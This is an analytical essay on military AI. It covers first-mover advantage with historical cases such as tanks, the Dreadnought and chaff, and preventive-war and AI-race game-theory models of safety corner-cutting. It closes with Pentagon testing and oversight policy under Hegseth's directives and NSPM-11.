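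Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily. A century ago, Germany could match Britain's new Dreadnought battleship within a few years. A modern stealth fighter has far more parts that affect one another, and engineering teams learn much of what they need to build it through experience rather than from documents a spy could steal. They compare China's J-20 fighter with the American F-22 and conclude that China struggled to match the F-22 despite extensive espionage.

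An AI model is much easier to copy than a stealth fighter, because its weights are a file and a perfect copy works as well as the original on suitable hardware. Training the next model still takes experience that the file does not contain, but Chinese laboratories evidently have much of it. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore fits AI models poorly, though it fits autonomous aircraft better because they also need sensors, engines and secure communications.

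In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that how quickly armed forces can adopt an innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much they must change their organisation. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and organisational change, so few navies mastered them. When an innovation is affordable but requires large organisational change, a rich, established military can lose its advantage to one that is more willing to experiment.

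AI seems to fit this second account well. Using a good model is becoming cheap. According to AISI, tasks that both models solved reliably cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. It is harder to reorganise units, retrain staff and decide when commanders should trust a machine, and a military cannot do these things by buying a better model. Money can still matter for large swarms or dedicated data centres.

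Radar is an older example of an organisational advantage. Cronin argues that German radar was technically ahead at the start of the Second World War, but that the British built theirs into every part of their air defence. The National Academies committee thought the British sets were better, so the example is less clear than she suggests. Her example of American submarines has stronger numerical evidence. Peacetime training had taught their commanders to stay hidden and attack by sonar, but only 31 of 4,873 known wartime attacks used sonar to direct them. In 1942 the Navy removed 30 per cent of the commanders, and more aggressive officers changed the tactics.

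Analysts cannot easily tell whether China or the United States is adopting military AI faster. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. The date of a request is the earliest point from which analysts could time adoption. To calculate a lead in fielded systems, they would also need to know when Chinese units began using each system and when American units began using an equivalent. Neither military publishes those dates consistently.

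## Whether fielding first pays

Fielding military AI first may not be worthwhile. First-mover advantage is the benefit of fielding a capability before a rival does, beyond the benefit of having it at all. In past cases, this advantage was often real but brief. Some people expect advanced AI to give the first country that has it lasting dominance instead. A rival that believed this would have a reason to attack before the AI was ready.

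### What an early user gains and loses

Armies learn things in war that they cannot learn in trials. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through a targeting platform called Maven. Kane and Chaudhry report that the command generated and ranked about 1,000 targets this way in the first 24 hours. That number measures how heavily the system was used, not how good the targets were, but staff working at that pace probably found faults that an exercise would have missed. China has not fought a major war since 1979 and has no comparable experience.

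An early user can also force a rival to pay for a countermeasure or to write off equipment it has just bought. If each version of a system supplies data and experience for the next, a small head start could grow.

First versions often work badly, and using one shows the enemy that the idea works and perhaps how to defeat it. A later adopter can copy what succeeded and put its effort into training and organisation. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends on how broadly a force integrates a capability, not on who fields the most advanced system first. They also warn that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. Early fielding could then delay real adoption.

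### The tank, the Dreadnought and chaff

Britain first used tanks on 15 September 1916, during the Battle of the Somme. It had about 50, and roughly a third broke down or got stuck before the attack began. The others helped the infantry take some ground but did not break through the German defences. Critics, including Winston Churchill, later complained that the army had given away the secret before it had enough tanks for a mass attack.

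German troops responded to British tanks with wider trenches, armour-piercing bullets and field guns aimed directly at the tanks. But Germany built only about 20 tanks during the war, while Britain used its experience to improve its machines and tactics. At Amiens in August 1918, Britain attacked with more than 400 tanks, closely coordinated with infantry, artillery and aircraft, and advanced up to eight miles in a day. Being first had given Britain an advantage within two years, partly because Germany was slow to follow. Britain had lost that advantage by 1940, when Germany's armoured divisions used tanks better than the British army did.

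The battleship HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. It was faster than earlier battleships and carried ten heavy guns, where most of them had four. It outclassed every other battleship afloat, including Britain's own, so Britain's large lead in older ships lost much of its value. Germany laid down its first equivalent in July 1907 and had it in service in October 1909. Britain's lead in the new type was just under three years, and an expensive race followed.

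Britain probably could not have kept its old lead by waiting, because the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships. Going first gave Britain an early lead in the new ships, and it still had more dreadnoughts than Germany in 1914. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal for its larger ships. AI could also erase an existing military lead. If cheap autonomous weapons made aircraft carriers and crewed fighters much less useful, the United States would have the most to lose, as Britain did in 1906.

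The classic warning against holding back comes from Germany, which stopped work on chaff, the radar-confusing strips, for fear of giving Britain the idea. According to the National Academies committee, Michael Handel called this policy "ostrich-like" and thought it led Germany to lose the defensive battle over its own territory. He concluded that a government should not delay research, testing or production for fear of helping the enemy, because it should assume the enemy already knows as much as it does.

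Britain had held chaff back for the same reason, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. Arthur Harris, who led the British bomber force, recalled in a memoir quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* that the main objection was the possible effect on Britain's own defences. The Royal Air Force finally used chaff over Hamburg in July 1943 and lost only 12 of 791 bombers on the first night. German controllers then switched to using ground observers to track the main stream of bombers and broadcasting its position to large numbers of fighters. In March 1944 Britain lost 95 bombers in a single raid on Nuremberg, although moonlight also helped the German pilots.

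Britain gained from chaff even though it waited to use it, because it had chaff ready when its bomber force was much stronger than Germany's. Germany's mistake was to stop work, which left it without a good counter. The case strongly supports developing a capability early, but offers much weaker support for using it early.

British radar, which the Royal Air Force built into its whole air defence, shows how an early start can help. *Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) describes how Britain began investing in 1935 and had a working system by the time war began in September 1939.

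### How fear of coming second could lead to an attack

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would win should both prefer a settlement. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explained one way they can fail to reach it. Suppose state A is about to become stronger than state B. A can promise not to demand more later, but nobody can enforce the promise, and A will have a reason to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. B may choose to fight now, while its chances are better.

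In his model, the two states divide a benefit, such as territory, in every period. A would win a war with probability p1 now and with a higher probability, p2, from the next period on. War costs B an amount cB. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that states give to the next period compared with the present one. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would give up to avoid a war. The most A can offer before then is the whole benefit for one period. B will attack despite that offer if:

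**δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²**

Suppose, for example, that each period is a year, δ is 0.9 and A's chance of winning is now 50 per cent. If war would do B damage worth two years of the whole benefit, B attacks when it expects A's chance to rise to 58 per cent. If the damage would be worth 50 years of the benefit, as it might be in a nuclear war, no shift in power is large enough to make B attack. But the damage is measured relative to what is at stake, so a government that expected to lose its independence might accept losses that it would never accept over a border province.

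In this model, B attacks because it fears the peace terms A will be able to impose, not because it expects A to invade later. Fearon thought this motive was more common than preemption, in which a state strikes because whoever attacks first has a better chance of winning. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

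Fearon assumed that both states know when power will shift. In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Bas and Coe instead let a new military technology arrive by chance. They found that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. Because governments act on expectations, they may attack to prevent a shift that would never have happened, or hold back and then suffer one. War can start before either side has the technology if one side is more likely to get it and both expect a war once that side has it.

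Bas and Coe think expectations help explain why President Truman did not attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. American officials expected the Soviet project to take much longer than it did. The CIA failed to give accurate warning when it estimated mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb, but its error may have made war less likely.

Governments can rarely tell how far another state's weapons programme has progressed. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches another's nuclear programme imperfectly and waits to attack until success seems close. The bomb can still arrive as a surprise, or the watching state may start a war by mistake.

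Debs and Monteiro (2014) found in *Known Unknowns* that peace holds when a rival can see every decision to invest in arms, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. A state that can hide its programme may hope to finish the weapon before anyone can stop it. Its rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which followed a mistaken assessment of Iraqi weapons programmes, fits that pattern.

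Uncertainty can also keep the peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, another modelling study, assumes that states estimate future power from past and present capabilities, and concludes that earlier models predict too many wars. The two results can both be right, because a government has a reason to strike early if it suspects a hidden programme and a reason to wait if it doubts how much power a programme will bring.

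### Whether advanced AI could give a decisive advantage

A lead that a rival can close in months gives little reason for a preventive war, because the shift in power would not last. Some people expect advanced AI to give a much longer lead, a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". As the paper describes it, AI becomes able to do most AI research itself, so progress accelerates and any gap between the leader and its rivals keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to invent and mass-produce weapons until it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Believers call this ability a "decisive strategic advantage".

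Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure would give great power without cancelling nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would require more, such as the ability to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. They expect such a monopoly to come from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

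Being first may not be decisive, for several reasons. Chinese models have been matching American ones within months, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that it makes no sense to give up safety for so short a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports Fearon's argument that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Fearon's essay appears in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Production also takes time. If an AI designed a perfect missile defence in a week, factories would still have to build it, and rivals would have time to notice.

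None of this rules out a decisive advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online forum post, puts the chance of one above 50 per cent if one country alone develops superintelligence. But that figure is a judgement, and there is no past case to check it against.

If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, countries would have a reason to race, but racing would also be more dangerous because rivals would have a powerful reason to stop the leader in time. Without that prospect of dominance, coming second would do a country less harm, and there would be less reason to race. A government that publicly describes AI as a contest for permanent dominance gives its rivals a reason to consider an attack, whether or not the description is true.

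### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers would not wait for a rival to win. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. They believe the AI standoff is already the default.

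The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what the rival was building, and then hackers or insiders would secretly spoil a model's training. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, while insiders and hackers would still be a danger.

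MAIM is a possible answer to the commitment problem. A state cannot credibly promise not to exploit dominance, but the threat of sabotage might persuade it not to seek dominance. Debs and Monteiro's work supports this reasoning only where rivals can see one another's programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that a stable standoff would require each side to have enough visibility and ability to sabotage.

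A serious weakness of MAIM is that satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was obeying agreed limits. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and to agree on what each step of escalation means. These measures would help, but they require much of the cooperation that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

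Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. Even successful sabotage may not last, because a developer with backups could restart a spoiled training run. The attacker would then have to keep attacking and risk discovery each time.

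Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such dismissal looks less likely now that President Trump has declared that "whoever wins AI, wins". Rendall and colleagues accept that leaders might still risk nuclear war, as they did over Cuba in 1962, particularly if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race would also add to tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

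Burdette and Demelash, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compared three scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across most cognitive work. They judge war unlikely, but think a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. In Fearon's terms, a country with a monopoly becomes the declining state as soon as a rival starts to catch up, so the danger of an attack would continue after one country won the race.

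### Hedging, rapid following and resilience

A government can hedge by developing a capability without fielding it. It keeps up the research, builds prototypes and finds suppliers, so that it can respond quickly if a rival fields the capability first. Germany failed to do this with chaff. Hedging works best when a state can go from prototype to service quickly, as with software, and can learn most of what it needs to know from private tests. It works less well for a missile that needs a new factory, or for a system whose users can learn only in combat.

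Hedging can also mean limited containment of a rising rival. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. A hostile rising state normally has reason to fake friendliness while it grows. Limited containment reduces the reward for faking, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions, and the declining state can avoid a preventive war even if the shift in power is large. American controls on chip exports to China may work partly this way, but the model supports them only if China can still earn better treatment by cooperating.

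Rapid following means letting a rival pay for the first version and then matching or improving it. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship, the Gloire, in 1859. Britain had the larger and faster HMS Warrior in service by 1861 and soon built more ironclads than France could. Britain could safely come second because its industry was stronger and France did not attack in the meantime.

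A follower has to survive the time between when its rival fields a system and when it fields its own. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the rival will exploit that period, and that this would cost the follower $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so following is better if going first would cost over $5 billion more. Responding quickly reduces the chance of loss, but if the loss would be permanent, as a decisive advantage implies, even a brief exposure may be too long.

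The United States is already a follower in cheap drones, since Ukraine and Russia developed most of the tactics it now wants to copy. It cannot be a follower in frontier models while its own companies lead, but its armed forces could wait for other users to find a new model's faults. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the contest with China is a marathon to spread AI widely rather than a sprint to AGI. If so, an army could accept a delay of a few months on each model, provided it eventually used the technology in more units and used it better.

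Resilience is the ability to absorb a surprise and keep functioning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare counters to AI-enabled weapons and keep its options open, whatever course the technology takes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) measures success by the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopted AI later but had fewer disasters could do better by that measure.

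Backup communications, dispersed forces and crews trained to fight without AI would help against many kinds of surprise, so a government can invest in them without knowing what its rival is building. These measures work only while the country can survive the worst a rival can do. The United States and China can both count on surviving for now because each has nuclear forces that could retaliate after an attack. An AI system that could reliably track missile submarines would put that protection in doubt.

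## What models of a technology race say about safety

Even a brief advantage from fielding military AI first can tempt a government to shorten its tests. Economists and political scientists study this temptation with mathematical models. In most of them, each state chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no state can gain by changing only its own. Because the numbers in these models are mostly assumptions, the models can show how a race might make a technology more dangerous, but not how dangerous today's race is.

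### Two states that can cut tests

Suppose two equally matched states are building the same weapon. Each has a 50 per cent chance of fielding it first and a 2 per cent risk of a serious accident. A state that cuts its tests raises its chance of being first by 30 percentage points and its accident risk to 10 per cent. If V is the value of being first and D is the damage from an accident, cutting tests pays when:

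**0.3V > 0.08D**

In other words, it pays when an accident costs less than 3.75 times the value of being first. If V is 100 and D is 200, the state can expect these results:

| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| **State tests fully** | 46 | 16 |
| **State cuts tests** | 60 | 30 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by cutting tests whatever its rival does, so both cut them. Neither gains an advantage, both face the higher risk, and each ends up with a payoff of 30 instead of the 46 it would get if neither cut.

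The table assumes that an accident harms only the state that caused it. If every accident harms both states equally, each has the same incentive to cut tests, because cutting its own tests still adds 0.08D to its losses. But the outcome is worse, with each state ending up with 10 if both cut tests, compared with 42 if both test fully.

### Hostility, numbers and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

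A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

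**s = µ ÷ (e × n)**

The parameter µ sets how much differences in capability matter, and the maximum safety level, 1, means no risk of disaster. If µ is 1, two fully hostile teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five fully hostile teams, the risk is 80 per cent. With two teams that are half as hostile, it is zero. A larger µ also makes the race safer, because a team then gains less by neglecting safety.

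The risk also depends on what the teams know. For two teams, the formulas give these results:

| Capability range and hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its own capability might be ahead, so it has less reason to take risks than a team that knows it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners on safety if the second team is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". The last row of the table shows an exception. When hostility is moderate, teams that know their rivals' capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

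### When a small lead decides the race

In that model the highest score always wins, although real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended it to two states that can win or lose by chance:

**Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))**

A state's lead is its capability minus its safety, less the same figure for its rival. The "decisiveness" of the race, m, determines how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 62 per cent chance of winning if m is 5 and a 99 per cent chance if m is 50.

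Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because a small cut in safety then gives a state a much better chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer if they know each other's capabilities. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. In one example with strong hostility, public information is safer than private information when the decisiveness parameter m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

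Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting on safety in a race to build a new fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because the loser would be only slightly worse off. But they find that risk rises if the loser's work can also cause a disaster, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care and so takes less care. This version of the model fits military AI better, since both sides usually field their weapons.

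Their historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. They argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American build-up during the missile gap, but the build-up continued after the gap proved imaginary. The case is also better evidence of how many missiles a frightened state builds than of how well it tests them.

### When safer technology does not reduce the total risk

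*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version that it understands better. Both states consider a disaster worse than losing.

Making the powerful version safer lowers the risk each time a state uses it, but also makes states more willing to use it. Suppose the weaker version has a 5 per cent risk of disaster and the powerful one 20 per cent, so both states use the weaker one. If engineers reduce the powerful version's risk to 15 per cent and both states switch to it, the risk of each deployment triples.

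In one example from Stafford and colleagues, where hostility is low and one state is ahead, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17 per cent. If the risk is above about 20 per cent, both can hold back. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore do harm, because it could lead states that were holding back to deploy. Once states are using the powerful version, any further improvement reduces the total risk. More hostile states start using it at higher levels of risk, so safety research is more likely to help when hostility is high.

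Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait before sharing partial safety results with a rival power. That advice is hard to follow because nobody knows how complete the results for a real weapon must be before researchers should share them. It is also less relevant to systems that armed forces have already decided to field.

In this model, a race can be more dangerous when a hostile state is somewhat behind than when the race is close. The trailing state may gamble on technology it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and becomes more cautious. A state that is hopelessly behind, or not very hostile, tends to wait.

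*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives this idea some support. In the experiment, paired players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved a player one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved a player one and a half steps but raised that player's own risk of a setback.

In an experiment with 338 participants, those who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and people were more likely to choose it after their opponent had. The experiment was designed to test whether people would be more careful if the maximum risk was 90 per cent rather than 60, and it found no significant difference. The effect of race position was analysed only afterwards, and it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Governments also have advisers and much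 more to lose than the participants did, so they may behave differently.

### Whether rivals should know each other's position

The models give different results about information partly because rivals can use it differently in each. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side sets its safety level once and cannot respond later. A close rival is then a reason to hurry.

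*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and if either company gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race when that risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break away. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

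*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common limit on their research would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4 per cent.

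The companies would also slow to the 69-month pace if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a forecasting group's judgements, so the contrast matters more than the exact figures. Rival armed forces are unlikely to publish their weapons research, which limits how far the result applies to military AI.

For most military AI, the case for openness looks stronger than the case for secrecy. One improved drone or targeting model rarely decides a war, so decisiveness is probably low. The case for secrecy may be stronger for a technology that both sides expect to bring lasting dominance, because revealing that the race is close could make both sides hurry, unless they can also watch each other and respond.

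### When self-interest favours stopping

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. The model does not cover weapons in general. Each state can pause, which carries no risk, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control of the AI if it wins. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, relative to it.

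Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption, which makes room for restraint. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these outcomes:

| Harm from losing control (C) | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
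| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

If the technology is twice as uncertain, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A state with a large lead may pause while its rival keeps racing.

The middle row differs from a prisoner's dilemma because each state would prefer to pause if it were sure the other would too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued that the superintelligence race is a "trust dilemma" of this kind. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding risks such as misuse and proliferation to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

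The 15 per cent risk is an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. Each state chooses only once, so the model does not cover what happens if one of them cheats later. In the model, a state that pauses can still win the race without any risk, so pausing resembles slow and careful development more than a ban.

The result gives little reason to expect a moratorium on ordinary military AI. A malfunctioning drone can kill people, but most governments would consider that far less harmful than losing a war. Such accidents fall in the top row of the table, where both states race.

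### Whether safety really costs speed

These models assume that taking more care slows a state down. A common reply is that unreliable weapons lose wars, so a military has its own reason to test them even while racing. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre acknowledges that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust systems. They often buy equipment tougher than commercial versions, even if it is larger, heavier or harder to use.

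Suppose, in the two-state illustration, that being first has value only if the weapon works, and that fully tested weapons work 90 per cent of the time and poorly tested ones 50 per cent. Against a rival that tests fully, a state can expect 0.45V if it tests fully too and 0.40V if it cuts tests. The state no longer gains by cutting tests, even before counting accidents.

If its rival cuts tests, the state can expect only 0.18V if it tests and 0.25V if it cuts. Cutting is then the better choice if the harm from an accident is less than about 0.9V. The prisoner's dilemma has become a problem of trust, in which both states test if each is confident that the other will. The reply is partly right, because models that ignore reliability overestimate the pressure to cut tests. But a state that believes its rival has cut tests may still cut its own.

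A military learns how reliable a weapon is largely by testing it, so one that skips tests may not know how much reliability it is giving up. The American V-22 aircraft programme, under pressure to stay on schedule, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. In peacetime, a government may even benefit from an unreliable weapon, as long as its rival believes it works.

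The risk of harming its own side may not be enough to make a state careful. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still hold when a disaster hurts only the state that deployed the technology. They mention that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the US military rapidly adopted new aircraft.

Some testing can save time, because engineers can fix a fault more quickly if they find it before production starts. A military in a hurry still has reason to run those tests, and to check that a weapon hits its target. It has less reason to spend months looking for rare failures, such as a false alarm that might occur once in several years, because skipping that work saves time and seldom causes it to lose a battle.

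## Whether military AI is being tested less

Race models predict that rivals will cut testing. The Pentagon does not publish how long it tests each AI system or how often it skips a test, so outsiders cannot check that prediction directly. But it has fewer independent testers than in early 2025, more AI models to test, and a board that can waive many of its own rules. Each system therefore probably gets less independent testing, although President Trump ordered new test methods in June 2026.

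### What tests can establish

Test and evaluation formally checks whether a system performs safely and as intended under realistic conditions. Engineers usually start with developmental tests, which check a weapon against its specification. Ordinary troops then use the weapon against a simulated enemy in operational tests. A missile that hits every target when its designers operate it may do much worse when the crew is tired and the radio is jammed.

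Passing a test does not prove that a system never fails. If it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below:

**3 ÷ n**

With 300 trials and no failures, testers can rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent, and with 3,000 they can rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent. The trials also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange because an enemy will look for conditions they did not try.

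For a missile or a simple image-recognition program, this evidence stays valid until someone changes the design. Kane and Chaudhry call the traditional approach "test now, deploy forever" and argue that it is obsolete for generative AI models, which do many tasks and change constantly. A model that summarises reports well may be bad at ranking targets. Suppose a headquarters uses one model for 20 tasks and wants to rule out a failure rate above 0.1 per cent in each. It needs 60,000 trials in total without a failure, and may need to repeat them all for the next version. Computers can run the trials quickly, but people still have to write realistic cases and decide which answers are right.

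Reliability also varies greatly by task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but a single overall score would still be a poor basis for approving a model for every military use.

### The 30-day rule and the waiver board

Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release leaves little time for such work. In the January Department of War strategy, he made this speed a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that delivers slowly may lose the contract. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with problems in contracting and hiring. He also demanded monthly figures on how fast the leading projects deploy AI, but none on errors or accidents.

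The same strategy created the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements set only by Pentagon policy. It cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapon programmes. But many uses of a commercial model are not major weapon programmes, so policy rather than law governs much of their testing. The Pentagon has apparently not published a list of the board's waivers, so it is unclear whether they mostly removed duplicate paperwork or shortened tests.

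Kane and Chaudhry think the barriers removed so far were "long overdue for removal", but they object that the Pentagon has not added enough evaluation staff and facilities to handle the models it is now letting in.

Testing could last longer than 30 days despite the deadline. Companies could give military testers a model before its release, and units could begin with low-risk work. Hegseth set the same deadline for drafting emails and ranking targets, although using a new model to rank targets after a month is much riskier.

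### Cuts to the people who test

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it works. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ended the office's use of contractors and ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The armed services have their own testers, so operational testing can continue, but the cuts leave fewer people to check the services' work.

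A separate office oversees "responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for AI that is reliable, lawful and under human control. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported on it on 14 October 2026. By February the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and by April the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The working council that coordinates the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

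GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter. GAO's findings concern oversight rather than the tests. A unit could test a model well without help from this office, but the office's staff of three cannot check many units.

### New test methods under NSPM-11

President Trump asked for more testing as well as faster adoption in NSPM-11, his June memorandum on national security AI. The memorandum defines four properties every system must have. The tests in the last column are examples.

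| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Repeat one targeting task thousands of times |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied conditions, including unintended ones | Add fog, jamming or false reports |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue set objectives | Change the objective and see whether the system follows |
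| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action | Order it to stop halfway through a task |

Trump gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. He also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress pays for it. Some of the methods may stay secret, which would make them hard for outsiders to judge.

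Under President Biden, the government relied on a civilian standards body to test frontier models, and companies took part voluntarily. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that Trump's policy brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. A contract can force a company to cooperate, but the same officials who are under orders to deploy quickly will also judge whether a model is ready.

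Kane and Chaudhry complain that Trump named no office to take charge of assurance and directed no money to it. He did name the officials who must write the test methods, so the first complaint is slightly overstated. A more serious question is whether anyone will have the staff to use those methods.

### The autonomous weapons directive

Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. It covers weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own after a person has switched them on. A proposal to develop one has to pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), includes guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful.

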